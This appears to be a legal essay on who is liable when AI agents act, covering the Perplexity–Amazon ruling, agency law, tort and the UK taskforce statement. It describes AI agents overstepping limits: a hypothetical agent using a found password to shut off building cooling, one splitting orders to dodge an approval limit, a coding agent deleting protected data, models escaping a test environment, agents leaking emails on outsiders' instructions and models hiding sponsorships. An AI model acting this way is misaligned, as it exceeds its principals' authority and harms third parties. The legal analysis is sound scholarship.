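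The judges also worried that if Perplexity was committing a crime, its users might be guilty of helping. Courts read ambiguous criminal statutes in favour of the accused. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the decision but stresses how narrow it is. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," the court wrote. It left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's acts in other contexts, including tort. In a footnote it added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

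A user's permission can allow an AI agent to access a platform that forbids the agent, at least under these two statutes and on these facts, because the court did not consider the agent a separate visitor who needs permission. This tool view protected the developer here, whereas in *Moffatt* it made the business that used the chatbot responsible. But it may leave the user worse off. Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now bring its claims against Perplexity's users instead.

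Goldman also expects courts to look closely at what each developer does and to shift liability to the developer once it crosses a line that nobody has yet defined. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) advises companies that operate AI agents to avoid direct connections between their own computers and the websites their tools visit. This advice is sensible after the decision, but it shows how much liability now depends on an engineering choice that most users will never notice.

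On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit rejected a further attempt by Amazon to block Perplexity (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon had also just blocked Meta's Muse from its store, with a message that unauthorised AI agents violate the conditions of use that its customers accepted. Both moves rely more on contract law than on hacking law. Different evidence about the servers could also reopen the question of who was accessing what, because the August decision was limited to the evidence the court had at the time.

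### Should a faithful agent share its user's permission?

Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, agrees with the result but thinks the location of the software is a poor test. Many AI agents now run on their developers' computers. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, an errand that is lawful when the software runs on a customer's laptop might be unlawful when it runs in a data centre, even though the customer's request and the order Amazon receives are the same.

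Wu proposes that when an AI agent is carrying out a user's task, courts should presume that its developer shares the user's authorisation. The platform could rebut the presumption by showing that a particular visit served the developer's own purposes, such as collecting data for another product. Wu bases this test on agency law, under which delegated authority extends only to the principal's objectives and whatever is necessary or incidental to them. He avoids the problem of AI personhood by giving the authority to the developer, since a company can hold delegated authority, exceed it and pay damages.

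He also relies on *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which a police sergeant searched a licence plate database for payment. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he had the right to enter the database, even though he used it for a forbidden purpose. Wu argues that a customer who may enter an Amazon account should not lose that right because of the software they choose. A criminal statute must also give fair warning, and a user can hardly be expected to know which computer an AI agent is running on.

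Venable, writing before the appeal decision, took a narrower view of what a user can authorise. Authority determines what a representative may do on the principal's behalf, but it does not increase what other people must accept. A gym member can ask a friend to use the membership for a week, and the gym can still turn the friend away. Wu would let the gym cancel the membership or sue for breach of contract, but would not treat the friend as a burglar. Amazon has comparable remedies, since its terms let it close the accounts of customers who use forbidden AI agents. Wu notes that nothing in the record suggests Amazon had closed the account of anyone using the Assistant.

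That seems a fair answer for an AI agent that does what its user asked, but a less satisfactory one for an agent that does not. Suppose a customer asks for a price comparison and the software mistakenly opens the account settings and changes the delivery address. The developer gained nothing, so Wu's exception does not apply, and the visit would still count as authorised. But the change was neither part of the errand nor incidental to it, and a human assistant who made it would have exceeded their authority whether or not anyone profited. Wu's rule deals well with disloyal developers, but for simple errors it is close to the tool view.

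### Rules that do not need the agent's consent

Opponents of the analogy are right that a deployer and its AI agent do not have an agency relationship, because software cannot consent or owe loyalty. But several rules that bind principals to outsiders do not depend on that relationship.

Apparent authority is the clearest case for the analogy. Section 2.03 of the Restatement gives this power to "an agent or other actor", so a principal can be bound by someone who never agreed to represent it. The test depends on the principal's conduct and the outsider's reasonable belief, and a supplier can form such a belief about software as easily as about a human buyer. Similarly, the rule that defeats a supplier's claim if it knew the agent lacked authority depends on the supplier's knowledge and the limit the principal set. Ratification depends mainly on a principal's informed decision to accept what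 someone did in its name.

Actual authority needs more adjustment because it depends on what the legal agent reasonably believes. A court would have to replace that belief with a reasonable reading of the deployer's instructions. This may not be a very large change to the rule, since courts already ask whether a human agent's belief was reasonable.

The duties that a legal agent owes to the principal, including loyalty, obedience and liability for overspending, do not transfer to AI agents. A court could impose such duties on the developer, as Wu's approach would allow, but only if it found that the developer had undertaken to act for the user. Desai and Riedl's proposal to train models for loyalty might improve their behaviour without giving the deployer anyone to sue.

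One of the missing rules protects third parties. In US and English law, a person who makes a contract for someone else normally gives an implied promise, or warranty, that they have authority to do so. If they lack that authority, the third party can claim compensation from them, including the benefit it expected from the deal. A coffee supplier that failed to hold the wholesaler to an unauthorised order could therefore sue the human buyer who placed it, but would have no such claim if an AI agent had placed it. Borrowing only the rules on authority would make deployers better off than they are with human staff, and innocent suppliers worse off.

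A court could fix this problem by treating the deployer as having given the warranty itself. The wholesaler would then owe an innocent supplier roughly what it would have owed under the contract. It would owe nothing to a supplier that knew the order was unauthorised, because the warranty does not protect someone who knows this. For contracts, this version of the analogy would be very close to the tool view with an added defence against third parties who knew the agent lacked authority. Treating software like a human agent would therefore be a smaller change than it sounds, though it would give the wholesaler the protection that the pure tool view denied it.

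Accidents are harder to fit into agency law. A stranger whose files an AI agent deletes has not relied on anyone's apparent authority, and vicarious liability normally requires that a person committed the wrong. Critics of the analogy would therefore start with tort and product liability instead.

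## The view that tort and product liability fit better than agency law

Suppose the coffee wholesaler also lets its AI agent control the cooling in its unit of a shared warehouse. The agent must ask a human before changing anything outside the unit. One Saturday, to cut the electricity bill, it uses a password it found in a shared folder to enter the building's control system and turns off the cooling throughout the building. By Monday, a cheese importer in the next unit has lost $25,000 of stock.

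The importer has never dealt with the wholesaler and only needs to find someone who should pay for the cheese. Critics of the agency analogy think treating the software as a kind of employee makes this harder.

The law professors Anthony Bellia and Shawn Bayern object that the analogy adds ambiguity. A court that treats the software like an employee must decide what the software could reasonably have believed, whether it disobeyed an instruction or merely failed to process it, and which of an employee's duties still apply even though software cannot owe duties. Answering these questions does little to help the court decide whether the wholesaler should have let its software read that folder.

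Agency law also assumes that each legal agent has an identifiable principal. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, point out that several parties steer an AI agent at once. One company trains the model, another may run it, a third adds software and standing instructions, and the user types a request. Lee made a similar point about developers. Cheong and colleagues add that outsiders can also steer the AI agent, because it processes its user's request and the text of a stranger's email as parts of the same input. They describe AI agents that disclosed 124 emails, including bank details and medical records, after someone other than the owner called a request urgent.

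The word "agent" may also mislead the people who use the software. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier version of the same paper, warns of "misplaced reliance" by consumers who assume that an AI agent owes them loyalty. That assumption could cost them money. In tests of 23 language models that Cheong and colleagues cite, most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and hid the sponsorship. This risk is a good argument against treating software as if it had an employee's duties, but a weaker one against borrowing only the rules that protect outsiders, because a supplier's right to rely on appearances does not imply any duty to the software's user.

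### Why vicarious liability needs a human wrongdoer

If a human employee had turned off the cooling, the importer could probably have sued the wholesaler without showing that the wholesaler itself did anything wrong. Vicarious liability requires that the employee committed a tort within the scope of the job. Under section 7.07 of the Restatement, conduct falls outside that scope when it is part of an independent course of action that the employee did not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. An employee who breaks a rule to save the employer money still intends to serve the employer, so the instruction to ask first would not protect the wholesaler.

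But the employer is vicariously liable only if the employee is liable. If the employee had taken reasonable care, and the cooling failed only because the landlord had mislabelled the switches, the importer would have no claim against the employee or the employer. Software has no duty of care, so it cannot commit a tort for which the employer could be vicariously liable. Similarly, the wholesaler would not be vicariously liable for a runaway forklift, although it might well be liable for failing to maintain it.

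Several scholars, including Anat Lior, would fill this gap by holding users and developers liable whenever the software does something that would be a tort if a person did it. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that courts could apply this test to negligence. A court might assess a medical diagnosis by comparing the model's error rate with that of competent doctors. But once most competent doctors use the same model, the two error rates will match, and the comparison can never show that the model was negligent. If a general-purpose assistant burns down a smart home, there is no obvious group of humans to compare it with.

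Ramakrishnan also thinks the test focuses on the wrong party. Suppose a model tells someone that a poisonous mushroom is edible. If the model made up the answer, it looks negligent. If it found the answer in a bad database that its developer supplied, it may have behaved reasonably, and a purely vicarious rule would then excuse a developer who had chosen the database carelessly. A court could avoid that result by also applying ordinary negligence to the developer, but then the sensible answer would come from ordinary negligence rather than the vicarious rule.

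### The UK taskforce's statement

The fullest English account of how tort law applies to AI is a legal statement that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published on 7 July 2026. Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of the most senior judges in England and Wales, chairs the taskforce, whose other members include barristers and academics. Its statement concerns harm that nobody set out to cause. It does not bind any court, though Mishcon de Reya, in *AI and liability* (2026), expects judges to find it persuasive. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* notes that courts and practitioners have widely cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities. (The firm's head of AI advisory belonged to the expert group behind the new one.)

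The taskforce defines AI as "technology that is autonomous", whatever its technical design. It concludes that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI's own acts, because vicarious liability requires another legal person who is liable, and an AI is not a legal person. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly, and an organisation with a non-delegable duty can be liable even if it was not careless.

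Where no contract governs the loss, the taskforce expects negligence to decide most cases. A claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, causing foreseeable harm. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the taskforce thinks it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer, or both, would be liable for harm from an AI's autonomous acts, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Much would depend on what the AI can do and how closely somebody supervised it, or should have.

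In the warehouse case, a lot depends on how broadly a court describes the "kind" of act. Few wholesalers would foresee their software spoiling a neighbour's cheese. But a wholesaler that had heard about PocketOS, where a coding agent used an access token from an unrelated file, would struggle to argue that an AI agent using a password it finds is unforeseeable. If courts agree that such use is foreseeable, the English position on physical harm may end up close to the tool view.

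The taskforce is more lenient toward an AI's maker when a human misuses the AI. It compares the maker to a knife manufacturer, who knows that some buyers will hurt people but is not generally liable for a stabbing, because the attacker's own decision breaks the chain of causation. It also expects the makers of general-purpose models to be liable less often than careless users or the makers of narrowly targeted applications. That is reasonable for uses that a model's maker could not have anticipated. But it could leave the importer without compensation if the wholesaler has gone bankrupt and the developer says that it never designed its model to run a warehouse.

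English courts normally ask whether the loss would have happened without the defendant's carelessness. That can be hard to answer when nobody can reconstruct why a model acted as it did, and Cheong and colleagues add that the parties who shape a model leave little evidence of what each contributed. This is a problem for the tort view too. Mishcon de Reya explains that the taskforce partly answers it with a rule from industrial disease and medical cases. If several parties each breached a duty and contributed to a single harm, but no single contribution was necessary or sufficient to cause it, a claimant may need to prove only that a defendant "materially contributed to the damage". The rule does not help a claimant who cannot show that any of the defendants was careless.

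Claimants can lose part of their damages by being careless. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* gives the taskforce's examples of a user who ignores warnings or fails to step in when errors first appear. An importer that failed to respond to temperature alarms over a weekend might recover less than $25,000.

### Careless people and defective products

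A negligence claim against the wholesaler would depend on whether its staff were careless, for example by choosing software with a poor record, giving it access to far more than one unit's cooling, or ignoring earlier signs that it acted outside its task. This approach rewards precautions. A deployer that restricts its software's access and reads the logs lowers its risk of both accidents and lawsuits, whereas under the pure tool view the wholesaler would pay for the cheese however careful it had been. But the importer would have to find out what happened inside the wholesaler's business.

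Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that tort law needs refinement for AI agents but not an overhaul. On his economic analysis, AI mostly resembles traditional products, and uncertainty about what caused a harm resembles that in medical malpractice, where doctors often cannot say whether a different treatment would have saved the patient. He contrasts a driver who chooses a self-driving car, and can weigh the risk and buy something else, with a patient who does not know that the hospital is using AI. In the patient's case, only the developer and deployer can prevent the harm, because neither the patient nor the importer can do anything about it.

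Herbosch sees more difficulty with highly complex systems and with those that mostly benefit people who don't pay for them. A developer that must pay for all the harm its product causes, but earns only a small part of the value it creates, may decide not to sell it. This is one reason to require proof of fault before making developers pay.

Product liability lets a claimant sue the developer over the software itself. In California, someone who alleges a dangerous design must show that the design was a substantial factor in causing the harm, and the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. In the warehouse case, the importer might argue that the software should have been unable to use a password nobody had given it. That is a good claim if the developer wrote the software that controls which passwords the model can use, but it fits less well if the fault is in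 the model. As Ramakrishnan points out, developers train a model and discover much of its behaviour afterwards, rather than designing that behaviour line by line. The importer's real complaint may then be that the developer did not test the model enough, which negligence law addresses more directly.

Herbosch would treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, the category for a product that departs from its maker's own design, such as one cracked bottle in a good batch. This would help claimants a great deal, because makers are liable for such defects even if they took every care. The category is an imperfect fit, however, because every copy of a model has the same training data behind it. A court could not compare a defective copy with sound ones, as it can with bottles, so it would need some other standard for adequate data.

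English law offers less. The taskforce thinks strict liability under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 will mainly apply where AI is built into a physical product. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, counts software as a product, but only individuals can claim compensation under it, so a cheese importer trading as a company could not.

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin accept that AI programs act on behalf of people, but think the programs have no intentions of the kind people have. They therefore want the law to judge the programs by objective standards, such as reasonable care or strict liability, and place the resulting duties on the people who design, deploy and use them. They also think nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human with software. On that principle, the wholesaler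 could not escape liability by saying that its software meant no harm, and a court would compare what the software did with what a reasonable building manager would have done. Ramakrishnan's worry about finding a suitable human comparison also applies here, but more to tasks no human has ever done than to ordinary jobs like managing a warehouse.

Ramakrishnan proposes extending the malfunction doctrine to negligence to help claimants who cannot prove what a developer did wrong. Many US states already use the doctrine to let a jury infer a defect when a product obviously malfunctions. One version of his proposal would apply when a model behaves much as a human would and does something that would be seriously unlawful and harmful if a human did it. Another would apply when the model violates a clear expectation of safety held by users or outsiders. In either case, the claimant could reach a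 jury without expert evidence of the developer's carelessness, though the jury could still find for the developer.

The cheese importer would have a good chance of using this doctrine, because a human who used someone else's password to enter the building's system and cut off the cooling would be in serious legal trouble. The coffee supplier would not, because ordering too many beans is neither a crime nor unsafe, even when it breaks a clear instruction.

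### Wrongs that require intent

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act's intent requirement would also make a claim difficult in the warehouse case, because nobody at the wholesaler meant to enter the building's control system. The same difficulty arises for deceit. Freshfields reports the taskforce's view that a chatbot's false statement can amount to deceit only if a developer or user intended the false output, or was reckless about its truth, and also intended someone to believe it.

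OpenAI disclosed that in July 2026 several of its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, an AI software company. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) notes that no human had directly instructed the models to do so. Product liability may not help the victim either, because it covers products that a company has sold or distributed, and a company that is still testing a model may have done neither. Negligence applies whether or not anyone has bought anything, which Ramakrishnan regards as a major advantage.

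Paul Ohm, who raised the problem of the missing intention at the US Senate subcommittee's hearing on 30 September, also said that existing laws may provide some avenues for liability, as Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, wanted a simpler rule: "if you break it, you pay for it." He and Senator Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make both operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*.

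A court may address the issue before Congress does. The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The group is seeking an order barring OpenAI and its AI agents from entering other people's systems without permission, but not damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The California law generally applies only to someone who acted knowingly, so the group still has to connect the break-in with what people at OpenAI knew.

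Scholars disagree about whether the software itself could supply the missing intention. Ramakrishnan thinks an AI agent that can pursue ends in service of its goals has an intention in the relevant sense, whether or not it is conscious. Even if he is right, a court would need some reason to attribute that intention to the company, and the Ninth Circuit has just read the federal statute as referring to people. A company that knew its software was breaking in and left it running would be easier to hold liable, because its own staff would have decided to let it continue.

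Negligence law could remove the need to prove intention, but only with some changes. Ramakrishnan would have courts recognise a duty on developers to take care not to release AI agents that commit fraud or do other things that would be intentional wrongs if a human did them. The claimant would then have to prove that the developer was careless about fraud, not that anyone intended it. His closest precedent is *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners*, a 2023 case in which New York's highest court let the victims of a banker's fraud sue the bank for poor supervision. The bank knew or should have known that this employee might commit fraud. A developer whose own tests have shown its model deceiving people would be in a similar position.

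### Contracts and purely financial loss

The importer's claim is relatively easy because cheese is property. People who have lost only money usually cannot sue in negligence unless they had a special relationship with the defendant. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (New York, 1931), a lender lost money by relying on an audit that accountants had carelessly prepared for a client, and it could not recover for their negligence. Ramakrishnan illustrates the rule with a famous stock trader whose parrot escapes and gives market tips. The trader owes nothing to people who follow the parrot's advice, and under current doctrine a careless developer whose model defrauds a stranger is in much the same position.

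Jake Moffatt could recover his money because Air Canada owed him, as its customer, a duty to take care over what its chatbot told him. The coffee supplier might try a similar argument if the wholesaler's AI agent had assured it that a manager had approved the order. But the supplier would normally recover only its losses from relying on that assurance, such as the cost of shipping the beans, and not its expected profit. Tort law does not settle whether the wholesaler has bought the beans, which is the main thing both sides want to know.

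Tort law would also do little for a wholesaler that had to pay an unwanted bill, because product liability generally does not cover purely financial losses. The taskforce expects contracts to be the main way of dividing liability among the companies that supply and use an AI. For the wholesaler, the contract is the developer's terms of service, which include disclaimers.

Ramakrishnan also considers extending negligence here. If a small business's AI agent malfunctions and makes a customer an offer, and the customer loses money by relying on the offer, he sees a plausible case for letting the customer sue a careless developer, partly because neither contract law nor agency law seems to bind the business. Supporters of the tool view would dispute that last point, as would anyone who thinks apparent authority can apply to software. If either is right, the customer already has a claim against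 the business and less need for a new one against the developer.

### The warehouse under both views

Suppose the wholesaler chose the software sensibly, limited its access and checked its logs, and the developer tested it well. On the most generous version of the agency view, a court would treat the AI agent like an employee who broke a rule to save the company money, and the wholesaler would pay for the cheese. On the tort view, the importer would have no negligence claim against the wholesaler or the developer, and would bear the loss itself unless it could prove a defect. The taskforce accepts that, in the absence of fault, "the risk of harm lies where it falls".

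That seems hard on the importer, which gained nothing from the software and had no say in its use. Dalley's argument about foreseeable costs suggests that the wholesaler should be liable. A legislature could reach the same result by making deployers strictly liable for physical damage, without treating software as an employee.

Negligence law may provide a claim that agency law does not when an AI agent's overstep has nothing to do with its job. Ramakrishnan imagines an AI agent that is supposed to buy party supplies and, in an unrelated exchange, defrauds a stranger. Under the rules for employees, the fraud would probably fall outside the scope of the job, and the user would not be liable. Negligence has no such limit, so a developer that had ignored signs of deceptive behaviour could be liable even if the fraud was unrelated to the agent's task. But because the stranger has lost only money,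 the claim would succeed only if a court first accepted something like Ramakrishnan's new duty of care.

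## Actual authority when instructions run out

If a human buyer had placed the coffee order, a court would begin with actual authority, which depends on what the buyer reasonably believed the wholesaler wanted. A buyer who had to ask before spending more than $10,000 would have had no actual authority to spend $40,000 without asking. Most instructions are less clear, and even clear ones leave gaps. The wholesaler may never have said whether to pay extra for fast delivery, or whether four orders of $10,000 count as one.

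### How the test works

Under section 2.01 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, when a legal agent acts, the agent's belief about what the principal wants must accord with the principal's "manifestations" to the agent. A court therefore needs to know what the principal communicated, what the agent believed, and whether that belief was reasonable at the time.

Principals cannot rely on wishes they kept to themselves. If a shop owner tells an assistant to restock the shelves, while privately hoping that nobody will reorder the slow-selling tea, the assistant has authority to buy tea. An outsider's words cannot enlarge the assistant's authority either, so a supplier who says "your boss won't mind" does not change what the assistant may do.

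The agent must also actually hold the belief. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2024) includes a problem about a photographer's business manager, who may endorse and deposit cheques from publishers and believes that her authority stops there. She endorses a cheque with a line on the back stating that endorsement releases all claims against the publisher. Under section 2.01 she has no actual authority to release the photographer's claims, because she does not believe that she has it.

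Section 2.02 explains when a belief is reasonable. If the agent knows what the principal means by an instruction, that meaning governs. Otherwise the agent must read the instruction as a reasonable person in the same position would, given the context and the agent's duty of loyalty. A buyer who knows that the warehouse is full cannot read "take advantage of discounts" as someone without that knowledge might. Reasonableness is judged at the time the agent acts, so a reasonable purchase on Monday does not become unauthorised because prices fall on Tuesday.

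### Implied authority and the courier

Under section 2.02, actual authority extends beyond the acts a principal mentions to those "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". Lawyers call this implied authority. In an example from Saylor Academy's *Liability of Principal and Agent; Termination of Agency*, a hotel manager has implied authority to reorder stationery but not to rename the hotel. Desai and Riedl cite a 1999 Texas case in which authority to recruit workers for a remote chicken-processing plant included authority to deal with their housing and transport.

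In Desai and Riedl's example, a document has to reach an office 250 miles away by 9 a.m. the next day. At 3 p.m. an employer tells an assistant to get it there, then picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. FedEx would cost $150, UPS $100 and the US Postal Service $75. The assistant chooses FedEx.

They conclude that the assistant probably had authority, because the employer set no budget, the document was urgent and FedEx is a common choice. If the assistant paid personally, the employer would have to repay the full $150. The law did not require the assistant to find the cheapest adequate service. But the assistant's authority would not have covered a chartered plane. The case for FedEx would also be weaker if the assistant knew the office always used UPS.

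### When a human agent has to ask first

An agent's need to ask when in doubt follows mostly from the requirement of reasonableness, since no section of the Restatement states it outright. Guessing is hard to defend when a phone call would settle the matter. Sometimes the principal has also told the agent to ask. Section 8.09 requires legal agents to act only within their actual authority and to follow the principal's lawful instructions, such as "ask me first." A buyer who ignores that instruction breaches this duty even if the beans turn out to be a bargain.

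Agents can often act on unclear instructions without asking. In *Smith v. Union Savings & Loan Ass'n* (Supreme Court of Colorado, 1935), a lender sent its local agent, B. T. Smith, a cheque for $551.60 to clear taxes and charges on a borrower's property. Smith paid the overdue taxes and the current instalments of the charges for paving and a storm sewer. The lender said it had wanted those charges paid in full, and sued for $427.62. The court found the lender's letters ambiguous and Smith's reading reasonable, so the lender bore the loss. Smith had twice explained in writing how he understood the job, and nobody had corrected him.

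English law can be stricter about obvious ambiguity. In *European Asian Bank v Punjab and Sind Bank (No 2)* (1983), Robert Goff LJ said in the Court of Appeal that an agent who receives a patently ambiguous instruction may well need to get it clarified, if there is time, because modern communications had made this easy. That reasoning dates from the telex era and applies more strongly to software that can send a message in a second.

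Under section 3.09, actual authority also ends, without anyone withdrawing it, when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree to the act. Riedl and Desai give the example of a user who sends an AI agent to buy groceries, including eggs, just after an outbreak of bird flu. The instruction probably implies buying eggs at the best available price, but that price may now be more than the user would pay, and a human shopper would probably text the user to check.

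Some acts should make an agent hesitate even if the instructions are broad. A comment to section 2.02 lists three kinds: crimes and torts, acts that offer the principal no prospect of economic advantage, and acts with major legal consequences separate from the transaction the principal asked for. An example of the last is giving a lender a security interest in the principal's property.

The Kentucky Supreme Court relied on that comment in *Ping v. Beverly Enterprises, Inc.* (2012). Alma Duncan had given her daughter, Donna Ping, a power of attorney to do "any, all, and every act" that was necessary on her behalf. After Duncan had a stroke, Ping signed nursing home admission papers without reading them, including an optional agreement to take disputes to arbitration instead of court. Duncan later died, and her estate sued the home for negligence. The court held that Ping had authority over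 her mother's property, finances and medical care, but could not give up her mother's right to go to court when nothing required it.

The Kentucky Supreme Court later went further, requiring a power of attorney to state clearly that the agent could agree to arbitration. The US Supreme Court rejected that rule in 2017 because it singled out arbitration agreements for unfavourable treatment. The Restatement's comment doesn't have this problem because it applies to every kind of significant side agreement.

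Homeowners lost a similar argument in *Dye v. Tamko Building Products*. Their roofers had ordered and opened packages of shingles with the manufacturer's terms, including an arbitration clause, printed on the wrapping. A federal appeals court held the homeowners to those terms. The decisions are compatible because the roofers could not buy those shingles without accepting the terms, whereas the nursing home would have admitted Duncan without the arbitration agreement. By the same reasoning, an agent buying coffee probably has implied authority to accept a supplier's compulsory terms, but not to tick an optional box for a two-year subscription.

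### Emergencies and silence

The main exception is for agents who cannot ask their principals what to do. In *Bartlett v. Sparkman*, an 1888 Missouri case, a man sent someone to fetch a particular doctor for his sick wife. The doctor was unavailable, and asking for new instructions meant riding fourteen miles back. The court held that the messenger could hire another doctor at the husband's expense.

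California put a similar rule into its Civil Code in 1872. An agent may disobey instructions if this is "clearly for the interest of his principal" and "there is not time to communicate with the principal". Montana has nearly the same rule, in the Montana Code Annotated's *When agent may disobey instructions* (2013). Saylor Academy describes a narrower version that applies only if the circumstances were unforeseen and the agent acts to prevent substantial loss. English and Australian law sometimes go further and let one person bind another who never gave any authority, though an Australian textbook from Thomson Reuters says this "agency of necessity" arises only in rare circumstances.

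None of these rules would help a human buyer who wanted the bulk discount. Missing a discount is not a substantial loss, and it is far from clear that the wholesaler was better off with four times as much coffee as it had agreed to risk buying. The buyer could also have called the wholesaler to ask before ordering.

An AI agent can send a question instantly but may not get an answer until Monday. It would be odd to treat every unanswered message as an emergency, since deployers often run agents when nobody is at work. The requirement that circumstances be unforeseen handles this quite well. A wholesaler that leaves its agent running over the weekend can foresee that nobody will be available to approve a large coffee order, and the sensible reading of its instructions is that such orders wait. A failing refrigerator might justify an urgent repair, but an expiring discount would not justify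 placing the coffee order.

Section 8.11 also requires legal agents to make reasonable efforts to give the principal facts that they have reason to know the principal would want, or that matter to their duties. A human buyer who could not accept the $40,000 offer might therefore still have to tell a manager about it. Software owes no such duty, but Desai and Riedl point out that developers can make it report information and leave it little of the room a human has to disobey. An AI agent that reported every offer above its limit would give the wholesaler much of the information that section 8.11 is meant to secure.

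### What software can reasonably believe

The test of actual authority assumes that the agent has beliefs. Courts have no agreed way to determine whether an AI agent has beliefs or what they are. The wholesaler's logs might include a statement by the model that the discount justified exceeding the limit. That would be useful evidence, but a model's explanation may not match the process that led to the order. A human buyer may also give a false explanation, but a lawyer can cross-examine the buyer.

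A court could apply the test by replacing the agent's belief with the deployer's actual intent, since authority is supposed to reflect what the principal wants. But the Restatement has good reason to tie authority to what the principal communicated. If private intentions counted, a deployer could wait to see whether coffee prices rose before saying what it had intended. The lender in *Smith* lost because it had not clearly expressed the intention it later relied on. Often the deployer also had no intention, because nobody at the business thought about the situation before the software acted.

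A better substitute is how a reasonable human in the AI agent's place would have read the instructions. A court could apply this test by reading the instructions and hearing evidence about how the business works. The test also preserves the rule that only the principal's words and conduct count. If a supplier emailed the AI agent to say that a manager had approved the order, the agent might process the message like any other instruction, but a reasonable human buyer would know that it came from the supplier.

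It is hard to decide what that imaginary human knows. A buyer who had worked for the wholesaler for two years would know that the warehouse floods in spring, whereas the software might have only the information in its prompt. But the software might also have access to 10,000 emails, one of which mentioned the flooding. A fair rule might assume that the imaginary buyer has ordinary commercial knowledge and whatever information the deployer supplied for the task. That would encourage deployers to give their software the information it needs, since any gap would count against them.

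The last possible measure of actual authority is the set of permissions the software had. Permissions are much easier to prove than intentions or reasonable readings of the instructions, because the system records them. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) regard clear, structured limits on resources as the most reliable way to keep an AI agent within bounds, and would use written instructions mainly as guidance. In their example, a user could give the agent a credit card number and tell it to follow a budget, or have it buy through a booking service that stores the card and enforces a spending limit.

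### Why a credential is not authority

Technical permissions can work well as a safeguard but be a poor test of legal authority. Software engineers, as South and colleagues explain, use "authorisation" to mean determining what an authenticated identity may do. In that sense, an AI agent is "authorised" to spend $40,000 if the payment system's permission rules allow it. In agency law, the spending is authorised only if the principal wanted it. An office cleaner may have a key that opens every door in the building, but the key doesn't give the cleaner authority to read the director's files. Similarly, the access token at PocketOS allowed the coding agent to delete live data that it had been instructed to protect.

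Hacking law can give access more weight, as it did for the police sergeant in *Van Buren*, but his department clearly had not authorised him to sell licence plate searches.

Granting a permission is conduct, so it is still evidence of what the principal wants. Suppose the wholesaler gave its software a card with a $50,000 limit and said only "keep us stocked with coffee". A reasonable reader might infer from the limit that large orders were acceptable. If the wholesaler also said to ask before spending more than $10,000, that specific instruction should prevail over the card limit. The court in *Ping* relied on a similar principle, that authorising particular acts tends to show the principal did not intend to give a more general authority.

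South and colleagues propose narrowing the gap with a digital credential that identifies the user and the AI agent and sets out what the agent may do. Other businesses could check it before dealing with the agent. Software could translate a user's plain-language instructions into these permissions, though South and colleagues warn that the translation may contain errors that a human reviewer misses. Instructions can also become outdated as the task changes. The AI agent's authority may then have ended under section 3.09, but the credential will keep working until someone cancels it.

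### One order or four?

A court that asked how a reasonable human would have read the instructions would easily find the $40,000 order unauthorised, because the limit was clear, the software could have asked first, and there was no emergency. Asking what the deployer actually intended would probably give the same answer, although a wholesaler that had since found a use for the beans might describe its earlier intentions differently. If authority depended on the software's technical permissions, the order would be authorised whenever the payment system allowed it, and the written limit would be pointless.

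Suppose the AI agent instead places four orders of $10,000 each with the same supplier, a few minutes apart, to get the same discount. Each order is within the limit as written. A bank that refused any single payment above $10,000 would also let the payments through, though a daily limit would stop them. A court that looked only at these permissions would find all four orders authorised.

A reasonable human would probably see the four orders as a single $40,000 purchase. An approval threshold is of little use if a buyer can avoid it by sending several forms, and US federal purchasing rules have long forbidden officials to split purchases for this reason. A human buyer who split the order to avoid asking would probably also fail the test of actual belief, because they would know the wholesaler didn't want this. With software, a court would have to rely on the pattern of the orders. The shared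 discount is the best evidence here, because it shows that the supplier priced the four orders as one deal.

The answer would be different if the AI agent had placed one order a week as the stock ran down. A per-order spending limit normally allows that, even though the total is the same. Four orders on one day from four different suppliers would be much less clear. If the wholesaler's instructions really are ambiguous, the reasoning in *Smith* supports treating the orders as authorised, because the wholesaler could have written "per day" instead of "per order". The wholesaler's actual intent would depend on why it chose the limit. It may have wanted to control its total spending, or only to catch errors such as an extra zero.

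### Where the three views part

On the pure tool view, the supplier can enforce both the single order and the four small ones, so the meaning of the limit matters only inside the wholesaler's business. Under the agency analogy, the software had no actual authority to place the orders in either form, so the supplier would need another basis for its claim, such as a reasonable belief that the wholesaler had approved them. On the tort view, the split orders might show that the wholesaler was careless to limit each order but not the daily total, or that the developer had not tested how its software behaves near a limit. Neither finding would determine whether there was a contract.

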